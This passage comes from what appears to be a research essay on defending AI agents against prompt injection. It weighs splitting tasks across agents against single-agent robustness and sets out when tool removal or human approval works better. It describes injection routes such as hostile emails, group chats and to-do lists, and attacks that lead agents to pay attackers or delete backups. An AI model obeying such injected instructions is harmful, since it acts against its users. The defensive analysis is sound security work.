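A split may add little security if a single agent already resists nearly all attacks, as some recent models have in tests. GPT-5-mini, with no added defence, resisted 97.2% of the 22,899 attacks in Cheng and Tsao's collection. In a pilot test for *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, GPT-5.2 read 20 injected instructions and followed none, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL. Training also continues to improve. *PISmith* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, a model that learns to write injections. OpenAI reported several times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, with no measurable loss of ability. If only one in 1,000 attacks on a single agent succeeds, a split can prevent at most that one, while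 its drawbacks affect every task.

However, most of those scores come from fixed attacks, and people who adapted their attacks in the 2026 competition broke every model they tried. Attackers get better models too. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) cites GPT-Red as a method reported to succeed against the most advanced models. Results also vary with the route an attack takes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed only 2% of hostile emails but all 15 group-chat attacks. Owners also tend to give more capable agents more power, so each successful attack does more damage.

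With better models, the case for splitting weakens most where an attack could do little harm and somebody would notice it. It weakens least where an agent can do serious damage without review, because even a very low attack success rate doesn't limit the damage one successful attack can do. Stronger models may also lose less utility when a task is split, as they generally did under multi-CaMeL, though not consistently.

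### When splitting is the wrong tool

A split is unnecessary if no legitimate task requires an agent both to read outside text and to use a powerful tool, because the developer can simply remove the tool. An assistant that only summarises email, for example, doesn't need to be able to send it, so there is nothing for a second agent to guard. If only some tasks need the tool, software can grant it for those tasks alone. The software has to enforce that limit rather than leave the choice to the model. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that telling larger models how powerful each tool was reduced premature choices of an unnecessarily powerful one by half to two thirds, but most models still chose it after the standard tools had failed.

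Removing tools from an agent doesn't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tool. For example, paying a bill requires a payment tool, which an attacker could use to pay themselves. A split can help here if the agent that pays needs only a few facts that software can check, such as the amount and whether the supplier is approved.

**Every step needs the full untrusted text.** An agent that negotiates a contract by email has to read each reply closely before it decides what to offer. If a separate agent reads the replies first, the negotiator either gets the full text anyway or negotiates badly. Requests such as "do everything on the to-do list at this address" have a similar problem, because the outside text chooses the actions. Ma and colleagues found that standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded 87.5% of the time on requests of this kind, compared with 43.3%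 when the user had specified everything. Some defences kept the rate low by allowing only tools that read data, but then the agent can't do many of the jobs on the list. It makes more sense to let one agent read everything and draft the result, and have a person or fixed rules decide what happens next.

**A split is not enough when a single action can be catastrophic.** If one command can delete a company's only backups or empty its main account, some agent in the divided system still has that command. Dividing the work changes which agent an attacker has to fool and may make each attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Limiting what agents can pass to each other doesn't solve this if one of the permitted values triggers the command. The company should take the command away from the agents, require two people to approve it, or limit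 what it can do. Zhao and colleagues gave their agent a real cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance, so an attack that completely fooled the agent could take no more than that.
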